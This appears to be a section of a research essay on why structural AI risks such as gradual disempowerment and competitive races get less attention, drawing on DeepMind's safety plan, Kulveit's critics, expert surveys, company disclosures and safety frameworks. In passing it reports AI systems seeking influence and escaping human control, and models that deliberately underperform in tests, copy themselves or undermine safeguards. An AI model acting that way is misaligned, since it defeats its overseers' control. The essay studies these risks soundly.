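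The authors' disciplines are less likely to explain why the plan leaves out structural risks. Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the structural perspective in 2019, is one of its 30 authors. The plan also cites work by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues on gradual loss of control, so at least some of the authors knew the literature.

But the plan's longer discussion of structural risks makes the contrast less clear. The researchers say there that the causes of structural harm extend over such long periods that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. They add that their examples may or may not count as severe harm. These range from AI companions that distract people from real relationships to gradual loss of control. So the researchers probably had some doubts about severity as well. The need for a separate approach to each risk also isn't really about ownership, since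 a government with full authority would face the same long list of problems.

Google DeepMind's reason also applies only to developers. A charitable foundation can fund research on new institutions even if it cannot create them, and a legislature can create some itself. If foundations and legislatures also neglect structural analyses, their neglect must have another explanation.

### What Google DeepMind did later

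In December 2025, five Google DeepMind researchers returned to part of the excluded subject in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of more limited AI agents. For example, four agents could produce a financial analysis that none could produce alone if one collected a company's filings, another extracted the figures, a third analysed them, and a fourth assigned the work and wrote the report. The researchers propose keeping such networks in controlled markets, cut off from the open internet and the real financial system, with rules on trading, reputation and oversight.

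They also suggest why safety researchers have paid this possibility far less attention. Most assumed that AGI would arrive as a single system built by one institution, which could test and correct it before release. Researchers focused on this case partly because a network seemed a less likely route to AGI, and partly because a single system has a developer who can test it.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for outside researchers, together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and other funders. The company's reason for involving others was that "no single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone." Fourteen months earlier, it had given much the same reason for leaving structural risks out of the plan. The lack of an actor able to solve a problem alone therefore does not by itself prevent uptake.

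One change was in the technology. In *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*, Heaven reports that Rohin Shah, the plan's first author, thinks the mass-market arrival of agents creates a whole new class of risk. These agents work without human oversight and can take instructions from other agents. This fits the thin-evidence explanation, because researchers now had something to observe. It also fits the poor-testability explanation, because the funders asked for simulated marketplaces and other testbeds in which researchers can run experiments. Multi-agent safety may have been the part of structural risk that was easiest to study this way.

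Yet the company has also worked on a structural problem that is much harder to test. *Economic Policy for AGI*, another Google DeepMind paper, compares 24 labour, welfare and tax measures for a world in which AI displaces workers. It recommends building on a negative income tax, in which the state pays people whose income falls below a threshold. Google DeepMind's researchers studied this tax even though the company cannot introduce it, which suggests that the 2025 exclusion had much more to do with what belonged in a technical safety plan than with what the company considered worth studying.

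### Kulveit's account of his critics

In February 2025 Kulveit published an explanation of why people resist the argument for gradual disempowerment, based on about a year and a half of conversations. Many of these were with thoughtful people who could engage with other arguments about existential risk. Kulveit presented the explanation as his personal view, which his co-authors had not agreed on, though they had sometimes noticed similar patterns.

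Kulveit called the first pattern a shell game, after the trick in which a pea always seems to be under another cup. When he raised the economic step of the argument, people often replied that the state would redistribute the money. When he turned to the state, they trusted culture and democratic institutions to keep it in check, and when he turned to culture, they hoped for an economic or political fix. He found this especially common among people who specialized in one of these fields. One reader compared it to a bystander effect, in which every specialist expects the problem to be solved in a field they know less well.

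This comes close to the owner explanation, but the specialists' replies are also arguments that the harm is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy, the state and culture each have a 20 per cent chance of failing to protect people's influence. The chance that all three fail is 0.8 per cent if they fail independently, but 20 per cent if a single cause makes them fail together. Kulveit thinks there is such a cause, namely that all three need people less and less. A specialist who doubts this can reasonably point to the other two systems as safeguards, so whether the replies are a trick depends on whether the three systems share a cause of failure.

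The second pattern Kulveit described was a flinch, in which people seemed to follow the argument and then moved on to something more familiar. Some wanted to discuss details of the economic model, or whether machines would ever outcompete people at giving massages. Others treated the argument as a retelling of a story they already knew.

Almost any response can count as a flinch, which weakens it as an explanation. Changing the subject counts, but so does arguing about the economics, even though the argument might fail there. A fairer test is whether critics can state the argument correctly before rejecting it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did so in the comments under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Greenblatt explained that Kulveit and his co-authors expect people to lose influence even if everyone has a loyal AI representative,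 and then disagreed. A co-author confirmed that Greenblatt had described their claim correctly.

Greenblatt also went on to propose a remedy that gives AI developers a specific duty. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposes requiring developers to give other companies deep access to their models, so that those companies can adapt the models to the interests of different users. So a reader can think the scenario unlikely and still contribute to addressing it.

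A third response, mostly from alignment researchers, was to leave the problem to future AI. These researchers reason that aligned systems will solve gradual disempowerment if alignment succeeds, and that people are doomed anyway if it fails. Kulveit answered that a powerful AI system will probably not faithfully represent any ordinary person, because a company or government will have built it, and weaker AI will already have changed that institution's incentives and made people less important to it. He accepted that a sudden loss of control could come first, in which case the gradual problem would matter much less.

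Finally, Kulveit pointed to employers and careers. He argued that AI companies do not benefit from having their researchers engage deeply with gradual disempowerment, because the leading companies planned around technical risks and it is unclear whether those plans would help with this one. His example was *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei discusses cures for disease in detail, but on the economy he writes mainly that the current system will stop making sense and that society will need to discuss how to organise it. This is weak evidence about motives, because Amodei trained as a biophysicist and would have had more to say about medicine in any case.

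Kulveit saw similar pressures outside the companies, where people have built careers and funding around other risks. He guessed that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously, and thought it would be hard to persuade funders to support a project spanning several disciplines. This overlaps with the explanation about the authors' disciplines. His account also makes Google DeepMind's statement harder to interpret, because a company that would rather avoid a problem could truthfully say that the problem is hard for a developer to address.

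Kulveit ended by admitting that he did not really know what was going on.

### The readers' own explanations

Several readers thought Kulveit was overcomplicating things. One said that most people hear a short summary, think it is wrong, and don't trust the authors enough to read further. This reader had stopped after the executive summary and gave three reasons to think gradual disempowerment unlikely. They expected power to become more concentrated, AI to improve faster, and alignment to be hard for any goal. But they said they held these views weakly and would not normally have written them down. The first impression was probably genuine, but the reader may have come up with the reasons afterwards.

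Kulveit replied that most people ignore most arguments, and he was describing how people responded once they had engaged. The distinction is fair, but it limits what his account can explain, because uptake also depends on people who never talk with him.

Other readers blamed the time and effort needed to evaluate this kind of work. One said that people have far too much to read, that most grand theories about AI and civilisation are bad, and that authors underestimate how complicated their own theories are. This reader predicted that making the arguments 50 per cent better would increase uptake only a little, whereas a recommendation from someone prestigious would suddenly convince many people. Kulveit objected that the paper's introduction takes no more than ten minutes and little effort to read. The reader answered that ten minutes is a lot for someone who sees perhaps 100 interesting links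 a day. They had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and had not found it easy, even though they knew the authors and much of the related work.

One reader said that agreeing with new ideas changes little. They had supported many in comments but had rarely done anything more about them, because they had no time. Lack of time may well be a reason, but it applies to single-actor analyses too. It explains a difference in uptake only if structural analyses take longer to evaluate, or if readers find it harder to see what to do with them afterwards.

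Another reader thought the main cause was that these threats seemed vague, while other threats seemed more obviously real and more ready to work on. They suggested working through detailed examples of what states and democracies might look like in five years. A sceptic commenting on the original paper similarly wanted a simple story in which each step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems instead of shareholders or dictators. The sceptic also asked for more concrete empirical claims, and thought it might be better to work directly on keeping AI honest, preventing a global war and withholding property rights from AI than to attempt anything "systemic". Someone who followed that advice might reduce the structural risk without anyone counting their work as uptake of a structural analysis.

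The most candid reply came from a technical alignment researcher who had not read the paper but had heard similar arguments a few months earlier. They found the arguments important and did not know how to refute them. But they had many ideas about alignment and none about this problem, and they noticed an impulse to dismiss it so that they could justify carrying on with their work. This is better evidence for the flinch than anything Kulveit inferred about other people, because the researcher was admitting something unflattering. The researcher needed nobody's permission to study gradual disempowerment, and the reply suggests that they were held back by having no idea where to start.

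A forum writer on structural risk compared the focus on misalignment and misuse to *The Coal Question*, in which the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain would run out of coal. Because Jevons expected the shortage to end growth, he did not explore the effects of burning ever more fossil fuel, such as climate change. The writer feared that AI researchers were also concentrating on the first danger that came to mind. But Jevons is a single example chosen with hindsight, and the writer was also wary of drawing strong conclusions from past failures of prediction.

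### Sorting the reasons

| Explanation | Reason given | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | A developer can do little to create the norms or institutions needed | Google DeepMind's researchers |
| | Specialists expect another field to solve the problem | Kulveit, about his critics |
| Vaguer mechanisms | There is no detailed story in which each step is plausible | Two readers |
| Thinner evidence | The empirical claims should be more concrete | One reader |
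| Poor testability | Nobody gave this reason directly | |
| Authors' disciplines | A prestigious endorsement would help more than better arguments | One reader |
| | Few economists are involved, and projects across disciplines are hard to fund | Kulveit |
| Lower probability | Other outcomes, such as concentrated power, are more likely | Several readers, including Greenblatt |
| Outside the six | People don't know what to do, or lack the time to read or act | Three readers |
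| | Future AI will solve it, or the work does not suit an employer | Kulveit, about his critics |

The number of people in each row means little, because these readers are not a representative sample. They had all opened a long post about AI risk and cared enough to reply. Officials and grant-makers who never came across the argument left no comments, though their decisions matter more for funding and law. Kulveit thought that the patterns were somewhat specific to this group and that people elsewhere responded differently. One supporter said that a fairly senior employee of a large technology company, whom they barely knew, had sent them a link to the paper with an alarmed message.

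The empty row is also weak evidence against poor testability as an explanation. People rarely describe their own choices in terms of testability, and a researcher who calls another problem "more ready to work on" may partly mean that researchers can run experiments on it.

The replies weaken any explanation that relies only on how the argument is written. Some readers found the danger obvious, while others, such as Greenblatt, thought it would not be existential if each AI system were loyal to the person it served. They were responding to much the same text, so much of the difference must come from what they already believed about institutions and competition. Davidson's objections came from the same kind of disagreement.

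The row outside the six explanations may be the most informative, because the alignment researcher was not the only person who saw no way to help. A member of a newly launched research organisation, answering questions online, said that gradual disempowerment was within its scope and that some colleagues were quite worried about it. The member was less convinced, arguing that people would probably foresee the bad versions and act, that the more likely versions might be strange rather than bad, and that any bad outcomes would be particularly hard to steer away from. A critic replied that foreseeing a social dilemma does not stop it, and that the problem might become tractable only after a lot of work.

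This exchange shows how a missing remedy and a missing owner can be hard to tell apart. The speaker thought that the main implication, if the scenarios were right, would be a stronger case for developing AGI in a single project, perhaps run by several countries together, instead of in competing companies and states. Such a project would be an owner that could act on the race alone, but its members would first have to agree to create it.

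## Expert surveys of probability and responsibility

Expert surveys test two of the explanations better than comments under a post do, because they put the same questions to people chosen for their expertise, while commenters are self-selected. If readers neglect structural analyses because the harm is improbable, experts should rate structural harms as clearly less likely than misuse or misalignment. If the reason is that nobody is responsible for the harm, experts should struggle to name a responsible party.

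*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, asked experts about both probability and responsibility. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

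### Probability of catastrophe by 2030

The panel considered 24 risks. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Experts did this once assuming that companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them.

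"Competitive dynamics" is the most clearly structural of the 24. It covers developers or states racing each other, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. "Power centralization", in which AI concentrates power and wealth among its owners, is only partly structural because it could result from ordinary market competition or from one company's deliberate plan. By contrast, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to attack others, and "dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems able to cause mass harm, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident.

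| Risk | Experts who rated it | Chance of catastrophe with no new mitigation (95% confidence interval) | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

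Without new mitigation, the experts rated competitive dynamics about as likely to cause a catastrophe as misalignment, and a little over three-quarters as likely as dangerous capabilities. The confidence intervals overlap a lot. On average severity, which takes all five levels of harm into account, competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons all scored 3.49 out of 5, and power centralization scored 3.47. If attention followed these ratings, work on AI races would get nearly as much attention as work on misuse. The ratings therefore count against low probability as the main explanation, at least for races and concentrated power.

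The evidence is weaker for "multi-agent risks" and "loss of human agency", the categories closest to Hammond's and Kulveit's work. Neither was among the five most severe risks. With mitigation, the panel put the chance of catastrophe from each at 5 to 10 per cent, the same range as for competitive dynamics and misalignment. One panellist, who named gradual disempowerment, gave loss of human agency a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without mitigation and 5 per cent with it.

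### What counted as a catastrophe

These percentages look alarming partly because the threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low. It could be met by, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so financial losses above $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if no other harm was that severe.

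The researchers originally set the threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already do that much damage every year. One panellist calculated that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost a year's work, they would lose $100 billion in total. The panellist pointed out that this would count as a catastrophe, but could easily happen in a future that goes well overall. Another thought that AI-assisted scams had already passed the threshold, which they took to be $20 billion a year.

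The low threshold also raises the figures for single-actor risks. A panellist who rated cyberattacks wrote that these already do more economic damage each year than the threshold requires. So the comparison between risks may still hold, but the figures don't show how much of each percentage reflects mass death or permanent loss of control rather than a few years of heavy economic losses. The researchers acknowledge that their examples of catastrophe are not equally bad. Permanent authoritarian rule across the world, for instance, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

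Journalists drew different lessons from the study. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions". That sentence did not mention that financial losses also counted. PPC Land, a trade publication about online marketing, said the findings should shift a debate too focused on science fiction towards slower, structural harms.

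Stricter definitions produce much lower estimates. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at around 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Some of this gap probably comes from who answered, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do. The comparison between competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities might change with a threshold that high.

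The five-year horizon probably works against structural risks. A model could help someone make a weapon next year, whereas people might lose their influence over the economy and the state across several decades, with little damage visible by 2030. The researchers also suspect that experts can more easily picture a security disaster reaching the threshold than a gradual social change. One panellist still chose loss of human agency as a top concern for the next five years, and expected people to neglect it then, even though that might be the only time anyone could prevent the worst outcomes.

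### Specialists and overlapping categories

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. This makes their answers better informed, but it also means the figures in the table come from different groups. People often study what worries them, so specialists in AI races may give races a high probability, just as weapons specialists may for weapons. The low-probability explanation is mainly about readers outside the field, whose views these ratings don't measure.

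In another question, all 272 experts saw the full list of risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent, and power centralization came second, with 23.5 per cent. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6 per cent. So concern about concentrated power extends well beyond the people who specialise in it.

Competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices, although it tied for first on severity. Non-specialists may think it less dangerous than specialists do, or they may have picked the harm they feared rather than its cause. One panellist who chose it explained that it contributes to many of the other risks.

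This points to an overlap between the categories. Suppose a company racing its competitors releases a model too early, and a terrorist uses the model to build a weapon. An expert could count the deaths under competitive dynamics, weapons, dangerous capabilities or governance failure, all of which are on the list. Panellists handled such cases differently. One was thinking of severe accidents caused by cutting corners when rating competitive dynamics. Another gave the lack of transparency in AI systems a low rating because they counted its harms under the risks it leads to. A third described multi-agent systems as more of a catalyst for other risks than a risk in their own right.

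The 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics therefore includes an unknown amount of misuse and misalignment. Clarke and Whittlestone's objection to asking what share of AI risk is structural applies here too. The study shows that experts take competition seriously as a cause of catastrophe, but not that they expect it to cause catastrophes separate from those involving misuse or misalignment.

The panel also included few of the people whose decisions most affect uptake. Of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, twelve in government and nine at leading AI companies. Some panelists had nominated themselves, and the researchers think these volunteers may worry about AI more than other experts do. A company's safety staff could hold quite different views from the panel's, and what they disclose publicly may differ from what they think.

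### Why the study does not answer Davidson

The panel did not rate the scenario in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved. Its results therefore need not conflict with Davidson's guess that this scenario is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe.

Davidson would count a catastrophe from a race to release unsafe systems as misalignment, whereas the study puts it under competitive dynamics. Davidson expects power centralization instead of everyone losing control, so a high rating for power centralization fits that view rather well. Some panellists also had milder outcomes in mind. One discussed large AI companies forcing start-ups out of business, and another noted that the ten largest companies made up 38 per cent of the S&P 500 index.

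Loss of human agency sounds closer to Kulveit's argument, but the category also covers people who feel disempowered or become "cognitively enfeebled" because they leave too many decisions to AI. One panellist justified their rating partly by citing suicides linked to using chatbots as companions or therapists. These harms are serious, but they can happen without most people permanently losing their influence over society, so a critic could accept every number in the study and still think gradual disempowerment is very unlikely.

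### The 2020 survey of existential scenarios

An older survey addressed the disputed point more directly. In August 2020, Clarke, who later questioned the whole category of structural risk, worked with Carlier and Schuett to survey 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or humanity falling permanently and drastically short of its potential, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. The question had no five-year limit, and financial losses alone did not count as a catastrophe.

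In one scenario, a single hostile AI system quickly takes over the world, as in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Two more come from Christiano's post *What failure looks like*. In the first, AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, and people gradually lose influence over the future. In the second, many AI systems come to seek influence for themselves and eventually escape human control. The remaining scenarios are a war that AI helps to cause and the deliberate misuse of AI.

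Of the five scenarios, the war and the gradual loss of influence are the closest to structural harm, and the researchers rated them no less likely than the others. The median probability for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the mean was between 15 and 18 per cent. Many respondents came from the community that Kulveit later found so resistant to his argument. As a group, the respondents had already rated a slow loss of influence about as likely as a sudden takeover by one system.

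However, the similar averages hide strong disagreement. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 77 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 per cent or less. A researcher who puts 5 per cent on gradual loss of influence has a good reason to work on something else, even if the average is 15 per cent. So low probability estimates could still explain many individual decisions, even though the group's averages are higher. The respondents were also not very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

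The scenario labels do not separate structural harm from misalignment cleanly. The survey team grouped Christiano's gradual scenario with the two takeover scenarios because all three involve misaligned AI systems, and the median respondent gave the three together a probability of 50 per cent. Part of that total could also be counted as structural harm. A reader noticed that the survey's definition of catastrophe technically included a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI could have prevented, had it been built. The survey team agreed that the instructions should have been clearer but doubted that the problem had affected many answers.

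The "other" option had the highest median, at 20 per cent. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in a public write-up. This is relevant to the explanation about vague mechanisms, because researchers can evidently believe in a danger that nobody has yet spelled out, but others can hardly cite it, fund it or build on it. About 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their probability for the best-known scenario, superintelligence, since entering the field, perhaps because they now expected some other catastrophe to happen first.

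Few later surveys have divided the risk this way. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the surveys before it mostly asked about AI as a whole. For example, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent, which does not show whether they feared a rogue system or an arms race. The 2020 answers are more useful here, but they predate ChatGPT and most of the literature on gradual disempowerment, so they may not reflect what safety researchers think now.

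*Expert Survey* (2025) asked instead which research on AI reliability and security looked most promising, and ranked areas by multiplying experts' scores for importance and tractability. Research on interactions between multiple agents consistently ranked highly, so these experts did not see this part of structural risk as hopeless. They generally preferred practical testing to theory, and six of the ten top-ranked areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. This fits the explanation that researchers favour what they can test. But as few as four people rated some of the top areas, so the exact order is unreliable.

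### Who experts hold responsible

The Delphi panel also rated how responsible seven types of actor were for dealing with each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks, and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) did on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI usually got 2 or 3.

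If a risk's owner is whoever people judge responsible for it, structural risks therefore have largely the same owners as misuse and misalignment. The ownership explanation depends on a difference between the two kinds of risk, and the ratings show very little at this level. Experts disagreed more about the other actors. For example, they disagreed about whether companies that supply computing power should answer for multi-agent risks, which the researchers describe as a disagreement about values that more data would not settle.

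The ratings don't show whether any owner could act alone. Each rating combined an actor's obligation to lead, its skills and resources, and how much it contributed to the harm, so a company could score 5 for helping to cause a race it had no power to stop. The researchers acknowledge that they did not ask separately who could act, who should act, and whose action would be decisive.

Panellists had different ideas of responsibility. One objected that calling governance actors responsible for AI fraud was like calling judges responsible for crime, since their job is to hold others to account. Another argued that the makers of chatbots should not have to protect call-centre workers, just as the makers of solar panels do not have to look after coal miners. This panellist thought that duty belonged to the employers who chose to automate.

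The survey also asked about whole classes of actor rather than particular governments or companies. "Governance actors" includes every government and regulator in the world, which could presumably stop a race between AI companies if they all acted together. The survey did not ask whether a law or mandate had given anyone the task.

The mitigation scenario has a similar problem. It assumes that companies and governments make an effort, but in a race the hard part is getting them all to do so. With pragmatic mitigation, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by nearly 60 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 40 per cent for power centralization. The researchers warn that risks with higher starting estimates have more room to fall, but misalignment started at about the same level as competitive dynamics and fell less. The experts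 therefore seem to have thought competitive dynamics unusually easy to mitigate, given that effort.

One panellist did think this would be easy within the industry. Developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police one another and agree on minimum standards, perhaps with government encouragement. The panellist was less certain about races between countries. Panellists were more pessimistic about concentrated power. One pointed out that the companies building AI are also the best placed to profit from it. Another pointed out that practical safety measures don't address market power, and that antitrust law moves slowly.

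The researchers suggest why little might happen even if everyone agreed on who is responsible. Competition gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker regulation, so the two groups with the highest ratings may both fail. The researchers also warn of an "accountability sink", where many actors share a responsibility and none acts on it. Both explanations are plausible, but they are the researchers' interpretation, and the ratings do not test them.

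Some risks that already get plenty of attention also cannot be removed by any single actor. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, points out that if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities, the world may still be at risk from countries that do not. AI companies test their models for these capabilities anyway. The relevant difference may be that a developer can make its own model safer without waiting for anyone else, whereas a developer that drops out of a race may only lose its place to a competitor. If so, the ownership explanation should be about whether an actor can usefully reduce part of a risk on its own, even if it cannot solve the whole problem.

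## Company disclosures, safety frameworks and laws

Annual reports and safety frameworks are better evidence of uptake than experts' survey answers, which commit the experts to nothing. A company that names a risk in its annual report may later have to answer to shareholders for it, and an AI developer that puts a risk in its safety framework has publicly promised to watch for it. However, lawyers have usually edited these documents.

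### What large companies acknowledge

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, collected 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They took the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They looked for any statement recognising that one of the 24 AI risks rated by the Delphi panel existed or was relevant, whether or not the company described a response. A language model coded the passages, and people checked every result.

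Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. The others mostly acknowledged a few familiar ones.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies acknowledging it | Experts' estimate of the chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 50% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 40% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 54% |
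| Loss of human agency | 4% | 36% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 39% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 34% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 53% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 50% |

Most large companies say little about any of the risks that worry AI safety researchers, structural or not. Misalignment and dangerous capabilities did almost as badly as the risks with zeros at the bottom, even though researchers have studied them for years and they can be traced to a particular developer. The zeros are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that structural risks in particular are neglected.

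Two comparisons in the table are useful because the experts' estimates are nearly equal. One is between discrimination and misalignment, which have about the same estimated chance of doing severe harm, and people can trace either one to a single system. Yet 41 companies acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment, so something other than how likely the risks are or whether they are structural must explain most of that gap.

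Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics are also about equally likely to do severe harm, but only competitive dynamics are structural. Four companies acknowledged dangerous capabilities and none acknowledged competitive dynamics. The difference could well be chance, because if each of those four had been equally likely to acknowledge either risk, all four would have acknowledged the same one an eighth of the time.

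Among AI developers, though, the true difference is probably larger than these figures suggest. Saeri and colleagues left out model cards, which developers publish with each new model and usually use to discuss misalignment and dangerous capabilities. This omission hides more single-actor analysis than structural analysis, since developers have little reason to discuss a race in a document about one model. The sample also omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, because it covers only listed companies.

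The companies often described something narrower than the category's name suggests. PepsiCo warned that criminals could use AI to create malware, which counts as "weapons and cyberattacks". A quarter of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the "devaluation of human creativity", a category that sounds structural and covers the disruption of whole industries. Of these, Disney, Apple, L'Oréal and Qualcomm were writing about copyright. Salesforce's example of lost human agency was an AI agent that might send emails a sales manager had not approved. IBM, the only company to acknowledge multi-agent risks, described covert channels between agents, which is a security problem.

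Only one of the 200 companies acknowledged competitive dynamics, and it was describing other companies. Wolters Kluwer, which sells software and information to professionals, warned in an e-book that some vendors may be "tempted to cut corners or skip steps" to stay competitive. Palantir came close to doing so when it told an Australian consultation that self-regulation would not be enough to overcome the profit motive for careless deployment, but the researchers classed this as governance failure. The zero counts therefore depend partly on how the researchers separated the categories, and two people coding the same passage often chose different labels.

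### Probability, responsibility and self-interest

Across the 23 risks with usable ratings, companies were no more likely to acknowledge the ones that experts considered more severe (rank correlation −0.16, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). If companies left out structural risks because those risks were improbable, they should have mentioned more probable risks more often, but by the experts' estimates they did not.

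With so few risks, the interval still includes a weak positive relationship. Companies' own probability estimates may also differ from those of specialists. A board that has never discussed an AI race has no reason to think one as likely as a specialist does, so the low-probability explanation could still be true of what directors believe.

Companies were also no more likely to acknowledge the risks for which experts held them responsible. The panel rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers at an average of 4.8 out of 5 for competitive dynamics and 4.6 for discrimination. Of the 13 such developers among the 100 largest companies, none acknowledged competitive dynamics and 11 acknowledged discrimination. The panel rated companies that supply chips and computing power at only 2.4 for discrimination, but 12 of the 25 suppliers acknowledged it.

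If a risk's "owner" is whoever experts judge responsible for it, then having an owner made no visible difference to whether a company mentioned the risk. It is therefore hard to argue that structural risks go unmentioned because they lack an owner. However, the test could fairly easily miss an effect for developers, because their responsibility ratings fall between 4.0 and 4.9 for all the risks.

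Formally assigned ownership explains the pattern better. The most acknowledged risks are mostly ones where companies already have legal duties. Laws on discrimination, fraud, privacy and copyright predate chatbots, and American listed companies must describe publicly how they manage cybersecurity. But these are also the risks most likely to cost a company money, and the study did not separate the effect of legal duties from that of financial exposure.

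There is some evidence that cost matters. Companies were 7.4 percentage points more likely (95 per cent interval 4.0 to 10.8) to acknowledge a risk for each extra point of vulnerability to it that experts gave their sector on a five-point scale. Part of this may be because companies in some sectors write more about AI. Experts rated the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, as extremely vulnerable to almost every risk, and its companies also acknowledged the most risks. But none of its 18 largest companies mentioned competitive dynamics, the most structural category, although experts rated the sector extremely vulnerable to it.

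*What Corporate America Fears About AI* (The National Law Review, 2025) reports that more than 70 per cent of S&P 500 companies now flag AI as a risk in their annual filings, up from 12 per cent two years earlier. It describes the drafting of such disclosures as "inherently defensive", since a company warns investors partly to protect itself if something goes wrong. A warning about hackers serves that purpose well. But a company that wrote that competition was pushing it to release unsafe products would be giving evidence to anyone who later sued it, and a dominant company that warned about concentrated power would be helping the antitrust authorities. This is speculation, and it isn't one of the six explanations, but it would explain why the disclosures mention neither risk.

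### Which risks the developers' frameworks cover

Safety frameworks are more informative than annual reports because companies had to choose a short list of risks and say what would follow from each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that could automate the work of large teams of top researchers.

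Anthropic defines catastrophic risk broadly enough to include structural harm. The definition covers the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as well as threats to human existence, with no minimum number of deaths and no requirement that the harm happen all at once. Gradual disempowerment would easily qualify. But all four thresholds concern what an AI system could do or how much people rely on it, so none covers structural harm.

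The fourth threshold does include a structural concern. Anthropic wants to watch for automated research in any field where fast progress could upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now it evaluates only research on AI itself, for three reasons it gives: AI systems are probably strongest in this field, their work there is easier to assess, and faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats.

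This is close to what the testability explanation predicts, but even the tractable part has been difficult. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Anthropic clarified the threshold in April 2026 and revised it again in July, writing that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". The policy includes this risk even though it is hard to test, perhaps because the risk concerns Anthropic's own models.

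OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI considers a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

Slow harm could meet the last condition, because a process that takes decades may still be irreversible. Measurability is a bigger obstacle, for the same reasons that gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis are hard to test. OpenAI also applies the five conditions to a model's capabilities, so a race between companies, which is not a model capability, is excluded before any of the conditions are considered.

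OpenAI also lists some risks that it cannot yet measure. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "Research Categories" for capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the conditions. They include models that deliberately underperform in tests, copy themselves or undermine their safeguards, and OpenAI is developing tests for them. If poor testability were the only problem, some form of structural risk might be on this list, but none is. All of the listed categories concern what a single model might do, which suggests that structural risks are missing more because OpenAI organises the framework around models than because they are hard to measure.

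OpenAI removed persuasion, which could affect whole electorates, from its framework but still handles it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations into misuse. However, the framework has consequences that other documents may lack. For example, in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model was the company's first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

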